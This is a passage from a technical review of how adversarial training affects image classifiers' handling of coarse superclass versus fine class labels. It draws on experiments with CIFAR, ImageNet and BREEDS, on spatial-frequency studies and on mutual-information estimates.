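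The model also shows why adversarial training would discard such a cue. At a budget of 2, the classifier that uses both signs has 13% fine robust accuracy. A classifier that ignores x₂ and always picks the same sibling within each superclass has 42%, because it is right half the time when its superclass prediction stays correct under attack. Ignoring x₂ lowers clean fine accuracy from 84% to 50% but leaves coarse accuracy unchanged.

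The feature explanation includes the stronger claim that, in real pictures, fragile cues mainly help predict fine labels and robust cues mainly help predict coarse ones. Ilyas and colleagues ran experiments that are relevant to this claim, though they did not set out to test it. They chose a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training picture and altered the picture, within an L2 distance of 0.5, so that a standard network gave it the target label. They then relabelled each picture with its target class. Most of these labels look wrong to a person because only the non-robust features agree with them. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

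Ilyas and colleagues repeated the same experiment with coarse labels, using nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, including dogs, birds and insects, and an L2 budget of 3. The new network scored 87.9%. A network that always answered "dog" might score only around 58%, since dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in these groups. Non-robust features therefore also carry a lot of information about the superclass.

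In a stricter version, each true class always received the same wrong label, so the robust features pointed consistently to the wrong answer. Accuracy was 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet groups. The ImageNet figure is much weaker evidence, since a classifier that always answered "dog" might do nearly as well.

Robust features can also separate fairly similar classes. Ilyas and colleagues built a data set by altering each picture until its features in an adversarially trained network matched those of a CIFAR-10 training picture. Standard training on this set gave 85.4% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 48.2% under attack at an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% under attack for a network trained on the original pictures. Six of CIFAR-10's ten classes are animals, so the network could not have reached 85% if robust features only separated animals from vehicles.

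*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* also weighs against the strong claim. It compares class accuracies using data sets of robust and non-robust features, finds large differences between classes with both, and concludes that feature robustness has little influence on which classes are hard.

A more modest version of the feature explanation may still hold. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Such parts would help to tell a cat from a dog, but also from a truck, so a small cue isn't necessarily useful only for the fine label.

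Researchers also disagree about how much non-robust features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Such bugs give no reason to expect more confusion between sibling classes than between other classes.

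Comparisons between data sets are less helpful. *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (2019) found that an attack lowered accuracy more on CUB, a set of bird species, than on AWA, a set of very different animals, but the two sets differ in much more than the level of their labels. The paper also described pictures by attributes that people can name, and found that under attack these changed substantially for the birds but only slightly for the broader animal classes. One would expect the opposite if only tiny differences separated bird species. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (2020) reports that adversarial training cut one network's clean accuracy on CUB to 54.9%, but it gives no coarse score for comparison.

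### Fine detail and spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is one measure of how detailed a cue is. A Fourier transform splits a picture into wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, while high frequencies carry sharp edges and fine texture. If fine labels depend on high frequencies and adversarial training makes networks stop using them, the networks would confuse sibling classes.

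Good evidence supports the second half of this argument. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added noise of a single frequency at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures and recorded the errors. A standard network was very sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network resisted high-frequency noise far better but did worse at the very lowest frequencies. When the noise covered only a narrow band of low frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

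*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) and *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) also found that adversarially trained networks focus more on low frequencies. Huang and colleagues report that the changes made by attacks lie mainly in low frequencies, whereas Yin and colleagues found that this depends on the network, with higher-frequency changes against standard networks and lower-frequency ones against adversarially trained networks.

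The best evidence for the first half of the argument comes from experiments with people. Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2017), in *Object categorization in finer levels requires higher spatial frequencies*, showed viewers pictures of ducks, pigeons, cats, dogs and cars for 12.5 milliseconds each. Some pictures contained only low, only intermediate or only high spatial frequencies. Different groups of viewers had to tell an animal from a car, a bird from a cat or dog, or a duck from a pigeon.

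With low frequencies alone, viewers could tell animals from cars well but were inaccurate on the two finer tasks. As frequency rose, they got better at the finer tasks, especially telling ducks from pigeons, but worse at telling animals from cars. Two computer models of object recognition showed the same pattern. Each was trained and tested on pictures from the same frequency band, so the result reflects the information in the pictures and not only the way human vision works.

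These findings suggest that an adversarially trained network should lose fine distinctions before coarse ones, but this is an inference from separate experiments. Ashtiani and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks, and Yin and colleagues did not score coarse and fine labels separately. A direct test would filter an adversarially trained network's input images by frequency and measure coarse and fine accuracy in each band.

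"Low frequency" also means different things in the two studies. A 32-pixel CIFAR picture can hold at most 16 wave cycles across its width. Ashtiani and colleagues used 300-pixel pictures, which can hold 150, and their low-frequency filter let through most patterns of up to about 37 cycles. Every frequency in a CIFAR picture is low by that standard, so their result can't show that the higher frequencies within a CIFAR picture separate an oak from a maple. Their coarse task was also easy, since the only object that wasn't an animal was a car.

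A preference for low frequencies doesn't protect a network against every change to a picture's broad features either. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) altered features such as shape, location, texture and colour by adjusting the layers of a network that generates pictures, where earlier layers affect coarser features. Adversarial training against small pixel changes made classifiers less robust to the coarser changes.

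### Can a small change really turn an oak into a maple?

In the two-coordinate model, a successful attack makes the image more typical of another class, so even a perfect observer would change their answer. If this also happened with real images, some predictions counted as mistakes in fine robust accuracy would be correct, and no training method could remove them without causing other errors.

Ilyas and colleagues state that people still recognise the original class in their altered pictures, which look nearly the same as the originals. They support this with sample pictures, not an experiment on viewers. They used the ten CIFAR-10 classes and nine broad groups of ImageNet classes. People might easily recognise a tree after an attack but be less sure that it is an oak.

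With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, an attacker can darken the lighter side of an edge by 8 steps out of 255 and lighten the darker side by 8. This is enough to erase any contrast of up to 16 steps. The attacker can also reverse any contrast below 16 steps, but only those of up to 8 can be reversed at full strength. A tiger's stripes or the outline of a truck usually have far more contrast than 16 steps, but the texture of distant leaves in a 32-pixel picture may not.

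It is therefore most plausible that an attack truly changes a picture's fine class when the distinguishing details are already faint, and people may disagree about such pictures even before an attack. An experiment could test this by showing people clean and attacked CIFAR-100 pictures and asking for the fine label of each. The attacks would have to target an adversarially trained network, because the lower-frequency changes that fool it may look different to people from those that fool a standard one.

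## Do robust models organise classes by superclass internally?

Attacks show which classes a network predicts, but not whether it represents oaks and maples similarly internally. A classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer computes the logits from them. If adversarial training led a network to organise classes by superclass, sibling classes would have more similar features than they do after standard training. Training on oaks and maples might then help the network recognise a pine as a tree, even if its training data contained no pines.

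Bai, Yan and colleagues argue in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* that robust networks organise classes by superclass internally. They examine the networks' weights and features, then test robust networks on sibling classes missing from the training data.

### Correlations between class weight vectors

A network alternates between linear steps, which add up their inputs with fixed weights, and non-linear ones. The non-linear steps include ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and max pooling, which keeps only the highest of several neighbouring values. The non-linear steps make a pixel's effect on a logit vary from picture to picture, so no single set of weights connects the pixels to a class.

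Bai and colleagues get such a set by simplifying the trained network. They remove the ReLU steps and batch normalisation, which rescales values between layers, and they replace max pooling with average pooling. The result is a linear network:

ℓ(x) = Wᵀx + b

Here ℓ(x) is the list of logits. For CIFAR-10, W has 3,072 rows, one for each colour value, and ten columns, one for each class. Multiplying all the layers together is impractical, so Bai and colleagues instead calculate the gradient of each logit with respect to the picture. In a linear network this gradient is the same for every picture, and it equals the column of W for that class. They then compare the columns in pairs:

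C(i, j) = Wᵢ · Wⱼ / (‖Wᵢ‖ ‖Wⱼ‖)

A value of +1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, so any change to the picture that raises one logit also raises the other, while −1 means they point in opposite directions.

In a ResNet-18 trained against PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the values are close to +1 between two animal classes or two vehicle classes, and close to −1 between an animal class and a vehicle class. Bai and colleagues found similar blocks of values in a robust VGG-16 and on three other label sets with two or four superclasses. Networks with standard training do not show these blocks.

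The simplified network is a poor stand-in for the original. If all ten vectors lay exactly along one line, every logit would depend on the picture through a single number. The network could place a picture on a scale from vehicle to animal, but it would have very little information for telling a cat from a dog. The original robust network classifies about 84% of clean pictures correctly, so the steps that Bai and colleagues removed probably account for much of its ability to distinguish classes within a superclass.

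They answer this concern by training two small networks that are linear from the start. The adversarially trained one again shows blocks, this time with nothing missing from the matrix. But both networks are weak classifiers. The adversarially trained one reaches 29.2% accuracy on clean images and 20.8% under PGD, compared with 39.5% and 4.4% for the one with standard training.

Adversarial training could also produce blocks without the network learning anything about superclasses. In a linear network, adding δ to the picture changes the difference between two logits by (Wᵢ − Wⱼ) · δ. With an L-infinity budget of ε, an attacker can shift this difference by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values in Wᵢ − Wⱼ. If cats and dogs differ only weakly, the weights that separate them may help the attacker more than the classifier, and training will shrink them, making the two vectors more alike.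 On this account, a correlation near +1 means that the network has stopped using a fragile distinction between siblings. Similarly, ignoring the fine cue improved accuracy under attack in the two-coordinate model.

### Distances between class centres

The second analysis uses the full network, so it avoids the problem of the missing steps. Bai and colleagues average the features of all pictures in a class to get its centre Z, then measure the distance between each pair of centres:

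F(a, b) = ‖Zₐ − Z_b‖ / max over c of ‖Zₐ − Z_c‖

Dividing each class's distances to the other classes by the largest of those distances puts its farthest class at a distance of 1. On this scale, the centres of sibling classes (those in the same superclass) are closer together in robust networks than in networks with standard training.

This is better evidence of internal organisation than the weight correlations. However, Bai and colleagues present the distances as heat maps, without measuring how closely they follow the superclasses. The label sets also have few superclasses, which mostly look very different from one another. No matrix covers all 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, which include several groups of mammals that a robust network would have to keep apart.

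### Recognising unseen sibling classes

If a robust network has learned what the members of a superclass have in common, it should also recognise members it has not seen. Bai and colleagues tested this by training networks on some of the fine classes in each CIFAR-100 superclass and testing them on the rest. The networks could not predict the fine label of an unseen class, so the researchers checked only whether the predicted label belonged to the right superclass.

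The table shows the coarse accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on clean images, first for classes in the training data and then for unseen classes. The robust networks were trained at a budget of 2/255. Except where stated, training used four classes from each superclass and testing used one.

| Superclasses | Standard, seen → unseen | Robust, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Fish, flowers, household electrical devices, people | 90.9% → 80.8% | 87.9% → 82.5% |
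| Four chosen at random | 87.9% → 61.8% | 85.6% → 63.0% |
| Five | 89.0% → 63.0% | 87.4% → 68.4% |
| Five, with three classes for training and two for testing | 87.2% → 59.4% | 84.7% → 59.6% |
| Six | 87.3% → 56.5% | 84.5% → 56.8% |
| Four groups of mammals | 76.9% → 30.3% | 74.0% → 28.0% |

In the first row, the robust network loses 5.4 points of accuracy on unseen classes, while the standard network loses 10.2. Nearly two-thirds of this difference arises because the robust network starts from a lower accuracy. On the unseen classes, the robust network is ahead by 1.75 points. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so this lead is 7 images out of 400, and each accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points.

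The robust network is ahead in five of the six rows, though usually by less than 2 points. Bai and colleagues also found that robust versions of two other network designs were ahead on the first set of superclasses, by 1 point for AlexNet and 3.75 points for DenseNet-121. A small real advantage is plausible because the lead recurs across designs.

This advantage does not extend to superclasses that look alike. With four groups of mammals, both networks score barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Organising classes by superclass would help most here, since the groups are hard to tell apart, yet the robust network does slightly worse than the standard one.

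The advantage also depends on a small perturbation budget during training. For the four random superclasses, robust networks trained at budgets from 0.5/255 to 2/255 score between 62.5% and 64.0% on unseen classes, compared with 61.8% for the standard network. At 3/255, the robust network's score falls to 60.3%. The blocks in the weights and features come from networks trained at 8/255, and Bai and colleagues report no unseen-class test for networks trained at that budget.

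Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) ran a larger version of this test on ImageNet in *BREEDS*. They first edited the WordNet hierarchy to make its superclasses visually coherent, because some WordNet groups contain things that look nothing alike (umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings"). They then built four tasks with 13 to 30 superclasses each, training on half of the fine classes in each superclass and testing on the other half. In one task, the network learned "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese, then had to recognise Great Pyrenees and papillons as dogs.

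People who sorted the pictures into two unnamed groups at a time lost little accuracy on unseen classes. Standard networks, which had to choose among all the superclasses, lost more than 30 points in most cases. The next table compares a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 0.5. The number in each task's name is how many superclasses it has. The last column gives accuracy on unseen classes after retraining only the last layer on pictures of those classes.

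| Task | Standard, seen → unseen | Robust, seen → unseen | After retraining, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% → 62.5% | 89.9% → 63.0% | 79.3% / 80.1% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% → 51.2% | 87.5% → 50.7% | 77.6% / 78.9% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% → 58.2% | 90.8% → 56.0% | 86.0% / 87.2% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% → 41.8% | 88.2% → 42.6% | 76.6% / 78.8% |

Before retraining, the robust network has no consistent advantage on unseen classes. Santurkar and colleagues also tested a budget of 1 and a smaller ResNet-18, for 16 comparisons in all. The robust network is ahead in only two, both times by less than a point and within the margin of error.

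Santurkar and colleagues reach a slightly more favourable conclusion because they judge each network by the share of its accuracy on seen classes that it retains on unseen ones. On Entity-13, this share rises from 68% to 70% for the ResNet-50 in the table. It rises in about half of all 16 comparisons, but falls in every comparison on Living-17. A network can also improve this share by doing worse on the classes it has seen. Santurkar and colleagues stress that no method improved it by more than a few percentage points.

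The retrained networks are better evidence that adversarial training improves features. With a budget of 0.5, the robust ResNet-50 is ahead on all four tasks, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. But the robust ResNet-18 is behind on all four, so the benefit seems to depend on network size.

Two differences between the experiments could matter. Bai and colleagues trained on fine labels, so any grouping had to come from the images, whereas Santurkar and colleagues trained on superclass labels. The budgets in *BREEDS* are also very small for images of this size. An L2 change of 1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, moves each colour value by about two-thirds of one step out of 255. Still, a larger budget seems unlikely to help, since raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered accuracy on unseen classes in seven of eight cases.

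### Do robust networks make worse mistakes?

A network organised by superclass should make mild mistakes, but the evidence here points the other way. Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, one with standard training and one with adversarial training at an L2 budget of 1. They measured mistake severity by the share of mistakes that stay in the right superclass (q) and by path similarity, the inverse of the shortest path length between two words in WordNet, averaged over all mistakes. The two measures showed almost identical trends.

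On clean images, the standard network's mistakes were closer in meaning to the correct class than the robust network's. The robust network's mistakes remained considerably worse under untargeted attacks, even with L2 budgets between 1.5 and 2. Changes this large can be visible. In one example, a wheel appears on a ship and the network classifies the image as "automobile".

Abreu and colleagues show these results only as graphs, but figures from Ma and colleagues for the same data set and network design indicate how large the difference can be. Their q on clean pictures was also lower after adversarial training. Per 100 clean pictures, their network trained against L-infinity attacks made about 15 more mistakes than the standard one, and about 13 more of its answers fell outside the right superclass. If it repeated every mistake the standard network made, only about 12% of its extra mistakes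 stayed in the right superclass.

*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that some methods for reducing the average severity of mistakes work mostly by adding mild ones. Robust networks also make extra mistakes on clean images, but these mistakes raise the average severity.

The result under adversarial attack is harder to interpret because the two networks are scored on different images, as in the experiments of Ma and colleagues.

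Abreu and colleagues also compared the networks on CIFAR-100-C, which contains images with 19 kinds of ordinary damage, such as blur and changes in contrast. They added a third network, trained using the label hierarchy. At the lowest level of damage, the standard network had the highest q for 11 kinds, the third network for the other 8, and the adversarially trained network for none.

At the highest level of damage, the adversarially trained network made the mildest mistakes for 6 kinds and the standard network did for 4. Adversarial training therefore led to milder mistakes than standard training for at least 6 kinds and worse ones for at least 4. The published counts do not show which of these two networks did better for the remaining 9. The third network beat the standard one for 15 kinds, which must include all 6 that the adversarially trained network won.

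Abreu and colleagues suggest that the non-robust features that adversarial training suppresses help keep mistaken predictions close in meaning to the correct class. This fits the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, in which such features carried a lot of information about broad groups of ImageNet classes. A simpler possibility is that a network with less usable information about a picture makes more mistakes and worse ones. On iNaturalist-H, Jeanneret and colleagues likewise found that clean accuracy fell and mistakes became more severe as the training budget grew. Comparing a robust network with a standard network of equal clean accuracy, such as a smaller one, could separate the two explanations, but Abreu and colleagues did not include such a network.

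### Why class centres and mistakes can disagree

The findings of Bai and colleagues and of Abreu and colleagues can both be true, because how often a network confuses two classes depends on the distance between their centres and on how widely the images of each class are spread around its centre.

The matrix F contains only the distances between class centres, so it does not change with the spread of features around them. Suppose sibling centres are 1 unit apart, centres in different superclasses are 4 units apart, and features are normally distributed around each centre. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a picture lies closer to a given sibling's centre than to its own about 16% of the time, and closer to the centre of a given outside class about 0.003% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, these figures are about 40% and 16%, and F is the same. Mistakes outside the superclass are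 then common, since CIFAR-100 has 95 outside classes.

A robust network could therefore have class centres grouped by superclass and still make more serious mistakes than a standard one. Bai and colleagues do not report the spread within classes, so it is unknown whether this happens.

These experiments support the fairly narrow claim that adversarial training makes the average representations of sibling classes more alike when there are a few superclasses that look very different from one another. There is little sign that this grouping helps the network recognise unseen sibling classes, and it does not lead to milder mistakes on clean CIFAR-100 images.

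More recent work also gives reasons for caution, although it does not directly test how models group classes. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that vision models with more human-like representations were not always more robust. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness well, particularly those that measure whether a model relies on texture or shape. *Robust Alignment* (2026) argues that adversarial training may even make representations less faithful for some unseen pictures, so that a small change alters what the representation means but not what the picture shows.

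Dong and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning of vision-language models neglects superclasses, because existing methods match each image only with the text for its fine class. Their method therefore builds the class hierarchy into the representation. This step would be less necessary if adversarial training reliably produced that structure by itself.

### Transfer to finer classes

If robust networks group sibling classes together by discarding the details that separate them, their features should be poor at telling apart bird species or models of aircraft. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained standard and robust networks on ImageNet and reused them on 12 other data sets, which provides a test of this prediction. In the fixed-feature version, they trained only a new linear classifier on the unchanged network's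 features. In the full-network version, they continued training all the weights.

The table shows accuracy on clean images for five data sets with closely related classes, plus CIFAR-100. The figures for robust models use the training budget that worked best for each data set.

| Data set | Fixed features, standard → robust | Full network, standard → robust |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 38.5% → 44.2% | 86.2% → 86.3% |
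| Bird species (Birdsnap) | 48.4% → 50.8% | 75.9% → 76.4% |
| Car models | 44.5% → 51.4% | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Flower species | 91.8% → 92.1% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 91.9% → 92.1% | 94.4% → 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% → 81.2% | 86.2% → 89.2% |

With fixed features, the robust networks do at least as well as the standard ones on every fine-grained data set in the table, and clearly better on aircraft and cars. So adversarial training does not have to remove the details that separate closely related classes. The results for pets and birds are less surprising than those for aircraft and cars, because the networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 fine labels, which include many dog breeds and bird species.

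The size of the training budget matters a great deal. The best L2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but budgets about ten times smaller tended to work best for the other data sets. Salman and colleagues suggest this is because some data sets require finer cues. In their example, two classes differ only by δ in one pixel. A standard network could separate them perfectly, but a network trained to ignore changes up to ε would miss the difference if δ were smaller than ε.

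To test the idea, Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures in all 12 data sets to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR pictures, and then enlarged them again. A detail that covers one pixel of the small picture covers many pixels of the enlarged one, so erasing it takes a larger L2 change. Accuracy then depended on the training budget in almost the same way for every data set as it did for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The labels had not changed, so the bird pictures still had to be sorted by species. The best budget therefore seems to depend more on the size of the visible details than on how narrow the classes are, though Salman and colleagues do not regard the test as conclusive.

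They also found that robust networks kept improving on the new data sets as their width (the number of features computed in each layer) increased, while standard networks levelled off or got worse. This may help explain why, in *BREEDS*, adversarial training improved the retrained ResNet-50 but not the smaller ResNet-18.

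## How much information do robust models keep at each level?

A wrong answer can still be informative. If a network labels a picture of an oak "maple", someone who knows its usual mistakes can conclude that the picture probably shows a tree. Unlike accuracy, mutual information also counts this information. It can be split into a coarse part and a fine part, so both levels are measured on the same scale.

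The calculation starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, so the entropy of the true fine label Y is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The mutual information between Y and the predicted label Ŷ is the amount by which the prediction reduces that uncertainty:

I(Y; Ŷ) = H(Y) − H(Y | Ŷ)

Here H(Y | Ŷ) is the average uncertainty about the true label that remains once the prediction is known. A perfect classifier scores 6.64 bits and random guessing scores 0.

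Let Z be the superclass of Y. Anyone who knows the fine label also knows the superclass, so the chain rule of information theory gives

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Z; Ŷ) + I(Y; Ŷ | Z)

The coarse part, I(Z; Ŷ), is the information the prediction gives about the superclass. On CIFAR-100 its maximum is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. The fine part, I(Y; Ŷ | Z), is the information the prediction gives about the fine label when the superclass is already known, and its maximum is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

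### The calculation for one robust network

Calculating exactly how much information the models keep requires the full confusion matrix, which Ma and colleagues do not publish. We can estimate it from their accuracies if we assume that mistakes within the correct superclass are spread evenly over its other four classes, and that the remaining mistakes are spread evenly over the 95 classes outside it.

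Let F be fine accuracy and C coarse accuracy. Given a prediction, its own superclass is the true one with probability C, and each of the other 19 has probability (1 − C)/19. The remaining uncertainty about the superclass is

H(Z | Ŷ) = C log₂(1/C) + (1 − C) log₂(19/(1 − C))

For the fine part, suppose we already know the superclass. A prediction outside it tells us nothing about which member is the true class, because of the even spread. A prediction inside it is right with probability r = F/C, and each sibling has probability (1 − r)/4. This gives

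I(Y; Ŷ | Z) = C × [log₂ 5 − r log₂(1/r) − (1 − r) log₂(4/(1 − r))]

The table applies both formulas to the adversarially trained network, on clean pictures and under the fine-label attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Step | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine accuracy, F | 58.6% | 21.4% |
| Coarse accuracy, C | 69.8% | 37.8% |
| r = F/C | 84.0% | 56.5% |
| Remaining uncertainty about the superclass | 2.166 bits | 3.599 bits |
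| **Coarse part** (4.322 minus the row above) | 2.16 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Fine information per prediction in the right superclass | 1.366 bits | 0.464 bits |
| **Fine part** (C times the row above) | 0.95 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Total | 3.11 bits | 0.90 bits |

About a third of the coarse part survives the attack, and a little under a fifth of the fine part.

The fine part falls faster partly because the attack nearly halves the number of predictions in the right superclass, and under the even-spread assumption only those predictions carry fine information. Each prediction that stays in the right superclass keeps 34% of its fine information, the same share as the coarse part keeps overall.

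### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

Real mistakes are uneven, since networks mistake cats for dogs far more often than for frogs, and this unevenness can only raise the information figures in the table. Swapping the names of siblings, and of whole superclasses, in every possible way and averaging the resulting patterns of mistakes gives the even spread. Each renamed pattern carries as much information as the original. Mutual information is a convex function of the pattern of mistakes, so the average cannot carry more information than the original. Each part in the table is therefore a minimum for its accuracies. The surviving shares could still be higher or lower, because the attack may change how uneven the mistakes are.

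On CIFAR-10, a coarse accuracy that sounds high can hide a large loss of information. When the attacker targets the superclass, the adversarially trained network still tells animals from vehicles in 72.0% of pictures, but always answering "animal" would score 60%. The predicted group carries between 0.12 and 0.31 bits of information about the true group, depending on how the errors divide between animals and vehicles. On clean pictures it carries about 0.8 bits out of a possible 0.97.

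A further problem is that the attacker knows the true label. Suppose an attacker could turn every oak into a maple, every maple into a truck, and so on, with a different wrong label for each of the 100 classes. Accuracy would be zero, but the predicted label would still identify the true one and so carry all 6.64 bits. A small version of this effect occurs in the standard network of Ma and colleagues. Its fine accuracy under attack is 0.01%, but by the same formulas its predictions carry at least 0.40 bits. Of these, 0.08 bits are fine information that exists only because an observer can rule out the predicted class, which is almost never the true one.

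In *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) exploit this kind of regularity by using a record of earlier attacks to infer the original class from the class predicted after an attack. The number of bits measured under attack therefore depends on both the network and the attacker, and another attack with the same success rate could leave more or fewer bits.

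The estimate also depends heavily on which of Ma and colleagues' conflicting figures are right. With the values of q that they report separately, the network would keep about 55% of the coarse part and 10% of the fine part. The accuracies are probably the better basis for the estimate.

### What the features hold beyond the prediction

A network computes its prediction from its features, so the features contain at least as much information about the label as the prediction does. Researchers often look for any additional information with a linear probe, a single new layer trained to predict a label from the fixed features.

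Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, ran what amounts to a probe for fine labels. They replaced the last layer of ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 with a new one trained on clean images. The table gives fine-label accuracy before and after the replacement. The attack is 20-step PGD at the budget used in training.

| L2 training budget | Clean, original → new layer | Under attack, original → new layer |
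|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.7% → 64.2% | 36.1% → 36.7% |
| 1 | 58.0% → 57.6% | 22.5% → 21.4% |
| 2 | 49.7% → 52.3% | 13.1% → 8.2% |
| 3 | 37.4% → 46.0% | 9.5% → 4.1% |
| 4 | 27.4% → 39.6% | 6.4% → 1.7% |

At large budgets, the features contain fine information that the original last layer does not use. The new layer uses it, but the network loses most of its robustness as a result, so the extra information must lie in features that an attacker can easily alter. At the common budget of 0.5, there is almost no unused information. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where a new layer raises the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 0.03 points at a budget of 0.5 and by 2.6 points at a budget of 5.

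Carletti and colleagues tested only fine labels, so their experiment can't show whether the ignored information is mostly fine or also coarse. The results under attack also don't show what information an attack leaves in the features. An attack on the new layer changes the cues that layer relies on, but others in the same features might still point to the right class.

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) provide a sharper test of fine information on clean pictures in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*. They started with a standard and a robust ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the robust one at an L2 budget of 3, and retrained only the last layer and the normalisation step before it on other data sets, including one of 120 dog breeds. Because every picture in that set shows a dog, the superclass is already known and only fine information can help. Accuracy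 was 88.4% with the standard network's features and 66.3% with the robust network's. If mistakes spread evenly over the other breeds, these accuracies correspond to about 5.6 and 3.7 bits of information about the breed, out of a possible 6.9.

The dog pictures came from ImageNet, so both networks had learned to name breeds from much the same pictures. Robust features also did worse on bird species (35.9% against 53.6%) and car models (40.5% against 50.1%), but much better on house numbers (76.9% against 50.5%), which look very different from ImageNet pictures. The robust features of Salman and colleagues held up better on birds, cars and pets, but their networks were trained with much smaller perturbation budgets. This suggests training with a large budget makes a network lose many of the details that separate breeds.

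The nearest coarse counterpart is in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, where a robust ResNet-18 put 94.4% of pictures in the right superclass and a standard one 94.3%, after fine-tuning on sibling classes that neither had seen before. Coarse information was therefore equally easy to recover from both. However, the four superclasses were very different from one another and the robust network's perturbation budget was only 2/255, so a comparison with the dog breeds would mix the effect of the label level with that of the budget.

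### Features of attacked pictures

Feature inversion is less direct evidence of what information survives an attack. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to reconstruct ImageNet images from only the classifier's 1,000 logits. Four people compared the reconstructions with the originals and judged the robust network's version closer than the non-robust network's in 76.5% of cases.

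Teterwak and colleagues then altered images with the one-step fast gradient sign method, at a budget of 0.1, and reconstructed them from the new logits. Shapes and objects remained largely intact in the robust network's reconstructions, even though the predicted label was wrong. Some of the standard network's reconstructions changed much more, including a fire engine whose colour and shape changed until it was no longer recognisable. A robust network's logits can thus hold a good deal of information about the original object even when the highest logit is for the wrong class.

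These are selected examples under a weak attack, and no one measured whether viewers could still name the breed or only tell that the picture showed a dog. The rebuilding network has also learned what natural pictures look like, so it may add plausible details that the logits did not contain. One check suggests that fine information is lost. Teterwak and colleagues fed pictures rebuilt from unattacked originals back into each classifier. Among the pictures each had originally classified correctly, the robust classifier gave the same answer for 54% of the rebuilt versions, and the standard classifier did so for 49%.

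Standard networks also keep information about the original picture when they are attacked. *FDA* (2019) inverted the features of a standard VGG-16 and found that pictures attacked through the output layer produced reconstructions very similar to those of the clean pictures. The paper argues that this is why the network often predicts a class close in meaning to the original, or still ranks the original class high when it predicts a very different one. The paper's own attack targets the features and removes far more of the original picture from the later layers, so how much information survives depends on whether an attack targets the output or the features.

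### Information-bottleneck studies

Another group of studies builds on the information bottleneck, the idea that good features should contain as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the input. Terzi and colleagues use it to argue that adversarial training reduces information in general. Training that keeps the output stable under small changes makes the features less sensitive to the input. Less sensitive features retain less information about the picture once a little noise is added to the network's weights to imitate the randomness of training. They call what remains effective information. The theory explains how a robust network can allow near-perfect reconstruction and still be inaccurate, since details may remain in the features where the classifier can't use them. It covers information about the whole picture and makes no prediction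 about coarse and fine labels.

In *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) directly estimated how much information five layers of a network carried about the input and about the label, using 5,000 images at a time from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or STL-10. At the end of training, the robust networks carried less information about both than the standard networks did, on clean and attacked images.

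The estimates are hard to interpret. In a network without randomness, a layer with continuous values carries infinite information about its input, so getting a finite number requires adding noise or binning the values. Zhang, Qian and colleagues show that the result then depends largely on distances. The estimated label information rises when the pictures of a class cluster tightly, so a lower estimate for robust networks may mean only that their classes are more spread out. All three data sets have ten classes, and the estimates cover only those labels.

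A third study appears to find far more information than the predictions show. Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, added noise to each feature of a robust network to find the most noise it could take without spoiling the prediction. They kept the features that tolerated a lot of noise and set the rest to zero. On CIFAR-10, this raised a VGG-16's accuracy under PGD from 44.7% to 99.4%.

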